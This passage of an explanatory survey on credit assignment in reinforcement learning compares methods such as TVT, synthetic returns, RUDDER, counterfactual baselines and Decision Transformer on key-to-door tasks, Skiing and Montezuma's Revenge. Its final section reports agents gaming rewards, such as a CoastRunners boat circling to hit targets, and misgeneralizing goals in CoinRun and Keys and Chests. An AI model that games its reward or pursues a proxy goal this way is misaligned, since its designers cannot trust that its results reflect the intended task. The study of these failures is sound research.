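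- **Full returns help to keep value estimates accurate.** The pseudo-count agent learned partly from the sum of the rewards it actually received, which carries credit back over many steps at once. Without this sum, it still explored much more than an agent with no bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated.
- **A short horizon can be enough for a human-level score.** Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, had a median score of 5,108 with γ = 0.99. With the same settings, it did worse than random play on Skiing.

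Wayfarer's results suggest that the two games test different abilities, at least up to about 5,000 points. None of these experiments reports how often an agent saved its keys when it had the choice.

### Giving the agent the reward

A more decisive experiment would remove the exploration problem and see whether learning still fails. For example, each episode could start in front of an easy door, with the explorer holding a key that the last doors require. After the agent chose to spend or save the key, a fixed policy that plays the rest of the level well would take over. Random choices would then produce both outcomes often. Starting episodes nearer to the last doors or further away would vary the delay. If learning got worse as the delay grew, the cause would be credit assignment, provided the rewards along the way stayed the same. If the agent learned to save the key at every delay, exploration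 would be the more likely cause of failure in the full game.

Salimans and Chen came close to this design. They recorded one demonstration worth 71,500 points and started training near its end. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier. After about 50 billion frames of training, the agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500.

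This result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a very long game once it no longer has to find the route. But moving the start backwards also makes credit assignment easier, because at each stage the agent has to learn only a few new decisions and can already play what follows. Salimans and Chen compare this to dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working backwards from the end. In their simplified model, learning time grows with the square of the route's length instead of exponentially.

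They also report that the demonstration helped only when the starting point moved backward gradually. Access to states near rewards was apparently not enough. This could indicate a credit assignment problem, but hard-to-explore stretches may still have followed many of those starting points.

The score of 74,500 also depended on predictable conditions. With sticky actions, the same agent averaged 10,000 points, so it had not learned to recover well from small disturbances.

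Other researchers added demonstrations to the training data or rewarded agents for following them. Scores in Salimans and Chen's comparison range from 4,740 for an early method, DQfD, to 41,098 for an agent that learned from YouTube videos. Burda and colleagues note that several demonstration-based agents, including Salimans and Chen's, used a high discount factor for their best results. This is some of the best available evidence that delay still matters after the agent has been shown where the rewards are, though it comes from tuning choices rather than a controlled comparison.

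*Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) separates the two stages differently. An agent first explores without reward, and a planner then uses its data to pursue a reward chosen afterwards. In one failure, the planner was supposed to cross a particular room but first made a detour for an extra key. Planning failed in all five runs with data from RND and in two of five with data from the paper's own exploration method, so better exploration prevented some of the failures in the second stage.

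An agent may also struggle with this game because its network gradually loses the ability to learn, which is a separate problem from exploration and credit assignment. Networks can lose this ability as their data change, and *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each new room changes the images the network has to learn from. An agent might therefore find a reward late in training and still learn little from it.

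### Recent agents

The following scores come from different test conditions and amounts of training, so small differences mean little.

| Agent | How it finds rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Mostly random actions | 0 |
| PPO, run by Burda and colleagues | Random variation in its policy | 2,497 |
| DreamerV3 | Practice in a learned model of the game | 2,524 (median) |
| Human baseline | – | 4,753 |
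| Wayfarer | Learned multi-step behaviours | 5,108 (median) |
| RND | Novelty bonus | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, image cells | Search from saved states | 43,791 |
| Salimans and Chen | One demonstration | 74,500 |
| Go-Explore, cells with keys and position | Search with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

Wayfarer, from October 2026, learns short behaviours such as climbing down a ladder and can choose each one as a single decision. This helps it explore and reduces the number of decisions between an action and its reward. Lintunen and Machado tried to separate these benefits by using the behaviours only for exploration. Across ten difficult Atari games, performance fell overall but remained competitive on the hardest games to explore. Wayfarer's mean score on Montezuma's Revenge was 4,187, below the human baseline, because its five runs varied widely.

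*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) returns to search, running many copies of the game with random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the most points, with ties broken by RND's prediction error. Mhammedi and Cohan then train a policy backwards along the best routes, much as Salimans and Chen did, and report the best results by a wide margin among methods without game-specific knowledge. The restart rule seems to favour copies that spend keys early, since opening a door adds points immediately. Tracking unused keys in the surviving copies would show how the search overcomes this bias.

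Language models have been better at identifying the goal than at reaching it. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o identified the key as its goal but scored 0 because it couldn't carry out the moves. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write small programs that predict how objects in the game move. A planner using these programs collected the first key in both the original room and a rearranged version. It had seen fewer than a thousand frames of demonstration, none of which earned a reward, but it also relied on a separate program to identify the objects on the screen. A language model that chose actions directly scored 0, as did PPO after 20 million steps. Knowing how the game works made the first key much easier to find, as one would expect if the main difficulty there is exploration.

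In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 write programs to play Atari games. One program scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the value of the first key and one door. It followed a sequence of 86 preset moves and barely used what was on the screen.

We can infer little from these results about how far newer models could get. In November 2026, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among them. *AtariBench* selected games that a person could understand from a 30-second clip and avoided those with sparse feedback.

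## Which methods solve these tasks, and what do they assume?

The agents that learned Skiing in the experiments above used ordinary TD learning with a very long horizon. Other methods are designed to link an action directly to its late reward, or to remove unrelated rewards when comparing actions. These methods work well on some of the tasks, but each depends on an assumption about the task or the data.

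### Temporal Value Transport

Hung and colleagues designed Temporal Value Transport (TVT) for an agent with an external memory. At each step, the agent compresses its observations into a vector and stores it as a new row in the memory. To choose an action or predict a value, it compares a search vector with every row and reads a weighted average of the rows. A number called the read strength controls how strongly the average favors the best matches.

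An agent at the door in key-to-door must recall whether it took the key to predict its reward, so it reads the memories it stored in the first room. TVT treats a strong read as a sign that the remembered moment mattered. After each episode, it changes the rewards in three steps:

1. Find each stretch of the episode in which the read strength is above a threshold, and take the strongest read in it. Call its step t′.
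2. For every step t that lies more than one effective horizon before t′, add part of the later value to the reward: rₜ ← rₜ + α · wₜ′[t] · V̂ₜ′₊₁
3. Train the agent on the changed rewards in the usual way.

Here wₜ′[t] is the weight that the read placed on the memory of step t, V̂ₜ′₊₁ is the agent's value estimate just after the read, and α is a discount for the whole jump, such as 0.9. The number of steps between t and t′ doesn't appear in the formula. With γ = 0.96, ordinary discounting over 450 decisions would leave about a hundred-millionth of the door's reward. TVT multiplies that reward only by α and the read weight. The agent can therefore use a short horizon, which excludes most of the noise from the apples. In key-to-door, the return that TVT used to credit the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return.

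TVT learned to take the key in the original maze, but the same agent without TVT did not. TVT also learned Active Visual Match with 5-point apples faster than the agent without TVT learned it with worthless apples, and it succeeded with a 60-second interruption. A longer task, Key-to-Door-to-Match, has two apple phases. The agent must take a key, later use it to open a door and see a coloured square, and finally choose the matching colour. TVT solved this reliably by moving value from the final choice to the sight of the square, and from there to the key.

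Temporal Value Transport (TVT) assumes that the agent will recall the responsible moment when it predicts the later reward. Recalling a moment does not prove that it caused the reward, and Hung and colleagues warn that unnecessary memory reads can send value to irrelevant actions. When they tested this on tasks suited to ordinary discounting, the agent generally performed about as well with TVT as without it, but slightly worse on one task.

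Showing on the screen whether the agent has the key would make key-to-door easier for TD learning but could make it harder for TVT. The agent could predict the door's reward without reading its memory, so TVT might have nothing to transport. Similarly, in Skiing, the number on the screen at the finish already shows how many gates the agent has missed.

Raposo and colleagues raise two further objections to TVT. It doesn't divide a reward among several causes, so it is poorly suited to a final reward that adds up the results of many actions. It also needs the early action and the later memory read to be in the same stretch of training data, which is difficult when episodes are very long.

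### Synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues' own method learns how much each earlier state contributes to a later reward. The agent keeps a representation of every state in the episode so far and trains three small networks to predict the current reward:

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the current state predicts. Each c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and g(sₜ) is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether those contributions count toward the current reward. In key-to-door, the gate can stay closed for apples, whose reward is predictable from the current state, and open at the door.

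The agent then adds the estimated contribution to its reward as soon as it reaches a state:

r̃ₜ = α · c(sₜ) + β · rₜ

Raposo and colleagues call c(sₜ) a *synthetic return*. It depends only on the state sₜ, so the agent can compute it before the actual reward arrives. The agent is then rewarded as soon as it takes the key, and can learn to take it using ordinary TD learning with a short horizon.

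Raposo and colleagues first tested synthetic returns on the Chain task, a row of 17 states. The agent starts in the middle and takes ten steps left or right. If it visits a trigger state seven places to the right of the start, it receives a reward of 1 at the end. They put the chance of a random visit at 0.8%, the probability of seven moves right in a row, but the chance is about 2.1% if routes with a detour are counted. To imitate an infinite delay, they set the discount factor to zero for the transition to the reward. The standard agent failed because no value could pass back across that transition. The agent with synthetic returns solved the task reliably, and c was large at the trigger state and near zero elsewhere.

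Catch with delayed rewards tests whether a method can divide a total among many actions. The agent moves a paddle to catch balls falling down a 7-by-7 grid. In the standard game, it gets 1 point for each catch, but in the delayed version it receives the total only at the end. After 20 balls, a reward of 13 doesn't show which seven the agent missed. The agent with synthetic returns caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while the standard agent, IMPALA, averaged 13 after 200 million. Synthetic returns rose at successful catches and dipped slightly at misses. IMPALA did well with few balls, but its performance fell quickly as Raposo and colleagues added more. Extra balls lengthen the delay and make each catch a smaller part of the total, so either or both could explain the drop.

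In the key-to-door gridworld, the agent with synthetic returns consistently took the key and still collected all the apples. The synthetic return spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero when it collected apples. On Pong, which has no long delay, the method made no visible difference.

The most striking result was on Skiing, where the agent reached human-level performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. IMPALA without synthetic returns failed. The agent learned only from synthetic returns (β = 0), with γ = 0.99. This setting may also have removed the incentive to postpone finishing, because the agent no longer received the game's penalty at the finish.

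However, the plotted curves show the best four of 40 runs, each with randomly chosen training settings. Raposo and colleagues stopped the less promising runs early and report large differences between runs even within narrow ranges of settings. A researcher who trained the agent once could easily get a much worse result. The claimed 25-fold speed-up therefore compares the best runs of two agents, not typical runs. Raposo and colleagues also limited the agent's memory to 2,000 steps, the length of the longest episode in their setup. If each step was one decision, a stalled skier could waste less than half as much time as in Wang and Ueda's experiments.

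The method assumes that contributions are *sparse*, meaning that each state affects the reward at only one future state. This is true of the Chain task, delayed Catch, key-to-door and the gate penalties in Skiing. It would be false for a key that opened a 10-point door and later a 2-point door, because c gives that key only one number. The regression can also find a predictor that isn't a cause. If several earlier states predict the same reward equally well, the method doesn't determine which of them gets the credit.

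### RUDDER

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, uses reward redistribution, which replaces a late reward with estimated rewards at the steps that caused it. An LSTM reads the episode and predicts its total return after every step. If ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

r̂ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

Each action's new reward is the change in the predicted return from one step to the next. An action that raises the prediction gets a positive reward at once, and an action that leaves it unchanged gets zero. These rewards add up to the last prediction, so a correction at the end of the episode makes them add up to the true return.

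Redistribution keeps each episode's total reward the same, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest undiscounted return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this holds even if the LSTM puts the rewards at the wrong steps. Accurate predictions still speed up learning. When the redistribution is ideal, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent only has to estimate each action's average immediate reward. A poor redistribution leaves the delay in place and adds noise through the misplaced rewards.

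The LSTM's prediction can rise too late when the current screen already shows the result of an early action. If an icon shows that the agent has a key, the LSTM can rely on the icon at the last step, so its prediction rises at the door instead of at the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by giving the LSTM the changes between successive observations. The key icon changes only when the agent takes the key, so the LSTM has to store that event and its prediction can rise at that step. In Atari games, the LSTM receives the current frame as well as the change, so this only partly solves the problem.

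The benefit can be large, as in Trace-Back, a small gridworld where only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes to learn the task. A version of Q-learning that carries credit back several steps at a time needed about 187,000, and the fastest alternative needed about 36,000. The later moves are random and don't affect the return, so the LSTM has a simple pattern to find.

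Atari is a harder test because the LSTM has to learn from images while the agent's policy keeps changing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a PPO agent with and without RUDDER for 200 million frames on 52 games, with three runs per game. The final score was higher with RUDDER on 29 games and without it on 23. The team selected the first four games in the table as examples of delayed reward.

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
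|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Bowling gives points only after each turn ends, and a turn lasts more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, which shortened the delay for the PPO agent. In Hero, RUDDER's LSTM produced rewards for events that had not helped, and the score fell by half. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the failure in Montezuma's Revenge to exploration, since RUDDER can't redistribute a reward that the agent never finds.

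The same problem may explain the Skiing scores. Both correspond to about 4,500 decisions without a gate penalty, so the agents had probably almost stopped on the slope. If an agent doesn't finish, the LSTM has no gate penalty to redistribute. Runs this long also cause trouble because the LSTM trained on chunks of 512 steps, which puts an early gate and the finish in different chunks.

RUDDER therefore assumes that the agent has seen both good and bad outcomes, and that a network can learn to predict them from what came before. To limit the effect of poor predictions, the Atari agent weights the redistributed rewards by the LSTM's accuracy and relies more on the original rewards when accuracy is low. Even when the LSTM predicts the total reward accurately, the redistributed reward may be at the wrong step.

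Other researchers have simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one approach that learns a reward for every step by making the rewards' sum match the episode's return. Another approach, IRCR, divides the return equally among all steps. IRCR needs no network to identify which steps caused the return, but in a single successful episode it credits idle steps as much as the decisive one. The agent has to compare many episodes to tell them apart.

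### One episode under two methods

An example shows where TVT and RUDDER put the credit. Suppose an agent takes the key in half of its episodes and, whenever it has the key, opens the door for 10 points. Three places between the key and the door each hold a 1-point apple half the time. In one episode, the agent takes the key, finds all three apples and opens the door, for a return of 13.

For TVT, we assume that when the agent reads its memory at the door, it puts a weight of 0.8 on the moment it took the key, that its value estimate at the door is 10, and that α is 0.9. The key and the door are far enough apart that more than one effective horizon passes between taking the key and reaching the door. For RUDDER, we assume perfect predictions.

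| Event | Original reward | Return from this step on | Reward after TVT | Reward after RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 0 | 13 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Agent takes the key | 0 | 13 | 7.2 | 5 |
| First apple | 1 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second apple | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third apple | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent opens the door | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

TVT adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 points at the key and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The new rewards don't add up to the original return, so RUDDER's guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply to TVT. RUDDER starts with a prediction of 6.5 points, 1.5 for the apples and 5 for the door. The prediction rises by 5 points, to 11.5, when the agent takes the key. It rises by half a point for each apple the agent finds, because the agent had an even chance of finding it. Opening the door doesn't change the prediction because the agent was already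 certain to open it.

If the agent had left the key, TVT would have sent back nothing, since the value at the locked door is 0, and RUDDER would have given −5. The immediate difference between taking and leaving the key is therefore 7.2 points under TVT and 10 under RUDDER, regardless of how many apples the agent finds. A policy gradient on the original rewards would credit the key with 10 to 13 points, depending on the number of apples.

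The credit RUDDER assigns also depends on the policy. If the agent opened the door only half the time when it had the key, RUDDER would give 2.5 points for taking the key and 5 for opening the door. As the agent gets better at opening the door, credit shifts from opening the door to taking the key.

### Hindsight and counterfactual methods

Another way to assign credit is to consider how likely an action was once the outcome is known. Hindsight Credit Assignment, a method from 2019, multiplies each later reward by a coefficient for the earlier action:

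w = p(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) − 1

The numerator is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given what happened later. The denominator is the probability of that action under the agent's policy. In the example above, every episode with an open door began with the agent taking the key, so the key's coefficient for the door reward is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. An apple is equally likely with or without the key, so the key's coefficient for the apple reward is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The method therefore credits taking the key with the door's 10 points and none of the apples' 3 points.

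The result depends on which representation of the outcome the method uses. Hindsight Credit Assignment can use the state in which the reward arrived. If that state shows that the agent has the key, the state at each apple also reveals the earlier choice. The coefficient for the apples then rises from 0 to 1, and the key again gets credit for all 13 points, as in an ordinary policy gradient.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, address this with COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis). Its coefficients measure whether the agent would still have obtained the *reward* if it had acted differently, and the outcome is described by the reward or by features of the rewarding object. Collecting an apple therefore counts as the same outcome whether or not the agent has a key. COCOA assumes that this description leaves out irrelevant traces of earlier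 actions but still distinguishes one kind of reward from another. It also learns the coefficients from experience, so its estimates are unreliable for actions the agent has almost never tried.

Mesnard and colleagues instead use later events to improve the baseline. In their example, Alice, a beginner, plays a football match with an unknown partner, Megan. Alice plays badly, but Megan is excellent and they win. An ordinary baseline gives the team an even chance, so the win reinforces Alice's mistakes. If the baseline accounts for Megan's skill after the match, it predicts a win, and Alice gets little credit for it.

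Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), replaces the usual baseline V(sₜ) with V(sₜ, Φₜ), where Φₜ is information from later in the episode. The weight on an action becomes

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t. This doesn't bias the policy gradient if Φₜ is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the weight is then no larger than with the ordinary baseline.

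In their high-variance key-to-door task, Φ could be the value of each apple, which stays at either 1 or 10 points for the whole episode. With this value as an input, the baseline can predict a skilled agent's apple total almost perfectly. The idealised comparison that took about 32,000 episodes would then take only a few. But Φ must not include whether the door opened. If it did, the baseline would predict the door's reward as well as the apples', and taking the key would get no credit.

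The agent has to learn a suitable Φ, and Kim and colleagues found that this can go wrong. They reproduced CCA on a one-step task where random noise affects the reward. At the highest noise level, its gradient's bias was 8.7 times the size of the true gradient. CCA uses an extra loss term to encourage independence, and Kim and colleagues suspect that balancing this term against policy learning made training unstable.

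Their own method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), compares a real episode with imagined alternatives in which the agent acts differently but has the same luck. For a group of m episodes, one real and the rest imagined, the baseline for episode j is the average return of the others:

bⱼ = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ Gₗ, summed over all ℓ ≠ j

Suppose the imagined episode in our example has the same three apples but no key. Its return is 3, so the difference from the real episode is 10. If the real episode had no apples, the returns would be 10 and 0, and the difference would still be 10. An ordinary simulated episode would have its own random apples, which would add noise to the comparison.

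In the linear key-to-door task, RLB with a learned model of these alternatives did no better than PPO on average. Its success rate varied less across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points against 1.91 for PPO, while COCOA's results varied much more. To train and test its model, RLB also needed a dataset of 77,056 transitions in which pairs of transitions shared the same randomness. A simulator can produce such pairs by replaying its random numbers, but they usually can't be collected in the real world.

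The methods differed more on task interleaving. The agent chooses between objects in several contexts and sees the result of a choice only when it returns to that context, after making other choices and receiving other rewards. RLB with a learned model succeeded 99.99% of the time after about a million steps. The corresponding method with independent simulated episodes reached 93.6% with a learned model and 82.0% with a simulator. RLB with a simulator reached 99.7%, so sharing the luck appears to matter more than having a learned model. The comparison isn't entirely even because the versions with learned models made about four times as many policy updates and used models trained beforehand.

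RLB assumes that luck affects the alternatives in roughly the same way. Kim and colleagues built a counterexample in which luck determines which of two actions is better. With no shared luck to cancel, RLB's gradient had 3.45 times the variance of the method with independent episodes, and it learned slightly more slowly. When they added enough luck that affected both actions equally, the ranking reversed.

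### Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer avoids both TD learning and policy gradients. It learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For every step, the researchers add up the rewards still to come in that episode. They then train a transformer on sequences of these totals, states and actions, so that it predicts the recorded action:

π(aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ), where R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

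Return-conditioned methods give the trained model a high target return at the start of an episode and subtract each reward from it as it arrives. In the key-to-door task with an empty middle room, only episodes in which the agent took the key can have a positive return. Conditioning on a positive return therefore makes the agent more likely to take the key, without having to propagate value estimates back through the empty room.

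Decision Transformer succeeded 72% of the time after training on 1,000 random episodes and 95% of the time after training on 10,000. CQL, an offline method based on TD learning, reached only 13% with either dataset. A model that simply imitated the successful episodes did about as well as Decision Transformer, with 70% and 95%. The essential step seems to have been selecting episodes by their outcome, which is easy when the outcome is a single reward with no noise.

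The method assumes that a high return reflects good actions rather than good luck. We can calculate how much this matters in the original maze, where the apple total has a variance of 630 and the door is worth 10 points. Suppose half of the recorded episodes include the key, every agent with a key opens the door, and the apple total is roughly normal with a mean of 180. Among episodes with a return of R, the odds that the agent took the key are

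odds = exp[ 10 · (R − 185) / 630 ]

For R = 190, the average return with the key, the probability of picking up the key is only 52%. Even for R = 240, two standard deviations higher, it is 71%. A perfect sequence model would copy these probabilities and often leave the key behind. More data would make its estimates more accurate but wouldn't change the probabilities.

### What each success shows about its task

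The standard agent's failure on the Chain task is little evidence of how hard the task is, because Raposo and colleagues had blocked the only path through which it could assign credit. The success of synthetic returns does show that they can assign credit across a gap that TD learning can't. Delayed Catch is more informative about ordinary agents, since IMPALA could learn from the total reward given at the end when there were few balls.

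The best evidence that the original key-to-door maze and Active Visual Match test credit assignment comes from adding TVT to an otherwise identical agent. The agent could already store and retrieve a colour in the passive task, and TVT gave it no new way to explore, so its success on the active task suggests that it had lacked credit assignment. Gridworld versions of key-to-door provide weaker evidence, because Le and colleagues solved one with a better memory and ordinary TD learning.

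Skiing doesn't require a special credit mechanism, since MEME passed the human score after about 108 million frames, far fewer than the agent with synthetic returns needed. It also doesn't require a discount factor very close to 1, since synthetic returns worked with γ = 0.99. The agent has to learn about the early gates either through a long horizon or through rewards placed near them. RUDDER's result on Skiing suggests that the late reward and its redistribution don't help much if the agent stops reaching the finish.

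Linear key-to-door and the version with an empty room are poor tests for ranking new methods, because PPO solves one and imitation of successful episodes solves the other. Task interleaving is more useful, at least with the amount of training Kim and colleagues used. Their experiments compare COCOA, RLB and several standard methods on the same tasks, but don't include TVT, synthetic returns or RUDDER. A direct comparison would require running all of these methods on one version of key-to-door, with the same memory and several levels of apple variance.

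## Do the failures show agents pursuing a proxy?

A *proxy* is a signal or outcome that stands in for the intended one, either because designers trained the agent on it or because the agent learned to pursue it. An agent that gathers every apple but leaves the key behind appears to pursue apples instead of the full return, and a skier that stops on the slope appears to pursue delay. Only some failures on these benchmarks fit the definition. The distinction affects the remedy, since better credit assignment fixes some of these failures and makes others worse.

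### Three faults that look alike

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

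An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but it usually ignored the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a changed environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something else.

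In a pure credit assignment failure, the reward is correct, but the agent never credits the delayed part to the decision that earned it. The agent then has no information for learning either the right goal or a wrong one.

Checking where an agent earns its reward helps distinguish reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization and failed credit assignment. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on its training reward once the environment changes. An agent that fails at credit assignment already misses the late reward in its training environment.

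| Fault | Reward during training | Informative change to the task | Likely effect of a better learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | Correct the reward | Agent exploits the reward more fully |
| Wrong goal learned | High | Separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training | Uncertain, since the training data fit both goals |
| Late reward never credited | Low on the late part | Shorten the delay or reduce the noise | Agent earns the late reward |

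Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that a better algorithm can do harm when the reward is wrong, because it may find an intricate, unintended solution that a weaker algorithm would miss. Better credit assignment would help an agent discover the boat's loop, just as it would help it discover the key.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) illustrates similar faults with three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the reward doesn't match the goal. The paper's example of difficult credit assignment is Skiing.

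Delfosse and colleagues use Pong as their example of a misaligned goal. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%, and agents learned to rely on the paddle. When they hid the opponent, the agents played no better than random. This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the CoinRun result, because the agents may still have had the goal of returning the ball and used the opponent's paddle to locate it. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that can no longer play competently has a capability failure.

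### When the skier's training signal is the proxy

Reward clipping provides the best case for proxy pursuit. Under clipped rewards, the best policy in Skiing is to race past the gates, and Rainbow's score is consistent with that behaviour. A perfect learner would do the same, so the fault resembles the one in CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues define task specification broadly, to include auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. Under a definition that broad, a researcher who clips the rewards has misspecified the task, even though the game's own score is correct.

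Stalling is harder to classify because it is partly a failure of specification and partly one of credit assignment. At γ = 0.99, an agent that misses many gates can raise its discounted return by not finishing the run. A clean run still has a slightly higher discounted return, but the weak signal from the early gates makes it hard to learn. An agent that stalls has therefore improved on its training objective without finding the best policy for it.

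Stalling also doesn't prove that an agent is following a discounted signal, since DQN apparently stalled even with a discount factor that made stalling a bad choice. Wang and Ueda give a simpler example in which an agent avoids finishing even though it gains no reward by doing so. In a small gridworld, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off a cliff, and the episode ends at the goal. One learning method adjusts neighbouring value estimates only to make them consistent. If those estimates start too high, unfinished states seem better than finishing, and the learned policy goes in loops. Without discounting, the method failed to learn the task in a reasonable time. The reward penalised every extra step, although an observer might infer from the loops that the agent had a goal of staying in the grid.

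Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording both the return the agent trains on and the game's own score throughout training. If the training return rises while the game's score falls, the agent is getting better at a proxy. If stalling lowers both, the cause is more likely to be in the learning algorithm.

### Indifference to the key

Key-to-door differs from Skiing because taking the key is better than leaving it under any discount factor above zero. The agent loses no apples by taking the key, and it gains some discounted reward if it sometimes opens the door. Discounting can only make that advantage too small to learn from.

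An agent that ignores the key gains no extra apples. The simplest explanation is that it is indifferent to the key. An agent that preferred apples to the door's reward could behave the same way, because the task never makes it choose between them. The standard failure, ignoring the key, is therefore not evidence that the agent prefers apples.

Two of Hung and colleagues' results suggest indifference rather than pursuit of a proxy. A random number of apples hurt learning much more than a fixed number, but if the apples had been luring the agent away from the key, they should have been about as distracting in both cases. In Active Visual Match, the short-horizon agent chose the right colour if it had happened to see it, so it pursued the final reward competently but had not learned to prepare for it.

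A version in which the key cost apples would be more informative. Suppose the experimenter puts apples in the first room, too, so that an agent that walks to the key has time to gather fewer of them. The door is worth 10 points, so without discounting the key is worth taking at any price below 10. With γ = 0.998, the door's reward is worth only about 4 points at the time of the choice. The price at which a trained agent stops taking the key would then suggest a cause:

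- **Below 4 points:** An agent that leaves the key is giving up value even by its own discounted measure, so it hasn't learned what the key is worth.
- **Between 4 and 10 points:** An agent that leaves the key may have learned its discounted value perfectly. The discount factor has turned early apples into a proxy for the full return.
- **Above 10 points:** Leaving the key is correct.

A single 5-point apple falls in the middle range. When the agent has to give up no points, as in the original task, its behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the first two cases.

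An agent with no information about the door would also avoid a key that meant giving up apples, since the lost apples would be the only consequence it could learn about. A credit assignment failure that didn't reduce the apple total would then look like a strong preference for apples. The experimenter could test whether the agent knew the key's value by removing the apples from the first room after training and allowing no further learning. If the agent went to the key, it had learned that the key was worth something, but less than the apples. If it wandered, it had probably never learned the key's value, although the unfamiliar empty room might also have confused it.

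Removing apples from the *middle* room would reveal little, because the agent decides whether to pick up the key before it sees that room. Hung and colleagues trained other agents from the start with worthless apples, which shows what agents can learn without distracting rewards but not what the original agents already knew.

Taking the key never means giving up apples in the key-to-door variants described above, including the two that Raposo and colleagues added. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' Trace-Back task comes closer to such a tradeoff, because the agent immediately loses points for the correct early moves. Q-learning eventually solved it, though very slowly, which suggests that the learner lacked information about the late reward rather than having adopted the early one as its goal.

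### When agents collect too many keys

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment shows almost the opposite failure. The agent moves through a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which takes one key. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so keys are scarce and nearly always worth collecting. The test mazes reverse this ratio.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. The extra keys brought no reward, and the detours lowered the discounted return by delaying the opening of chests.

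These agents had learned that keys lead to reward, the connection that agents fail to learn in key-to-door, but they wrongly extended it to keys they couldn't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collection was easier to learn than chest opening because it happened more often while still correlating with chest opening during training. A delay could encourage such proxies, since an early event that reliably precedes a late reward gives the agent something nearer to pursue.

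Some remedies for long delays might produce the same error. If keys were always useful in training, for example, the synthetic return for a key might stay high even when the key is surplus. One test would be to train an agent with synthetic returns on key-to-door, then add ten keys but no more doors. An agent whose state includes the number of keys it holds could learn to ignore the surplus, but only if training included cases where extra keys had no value.

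More varied training is the main remedy in these experiments. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time.

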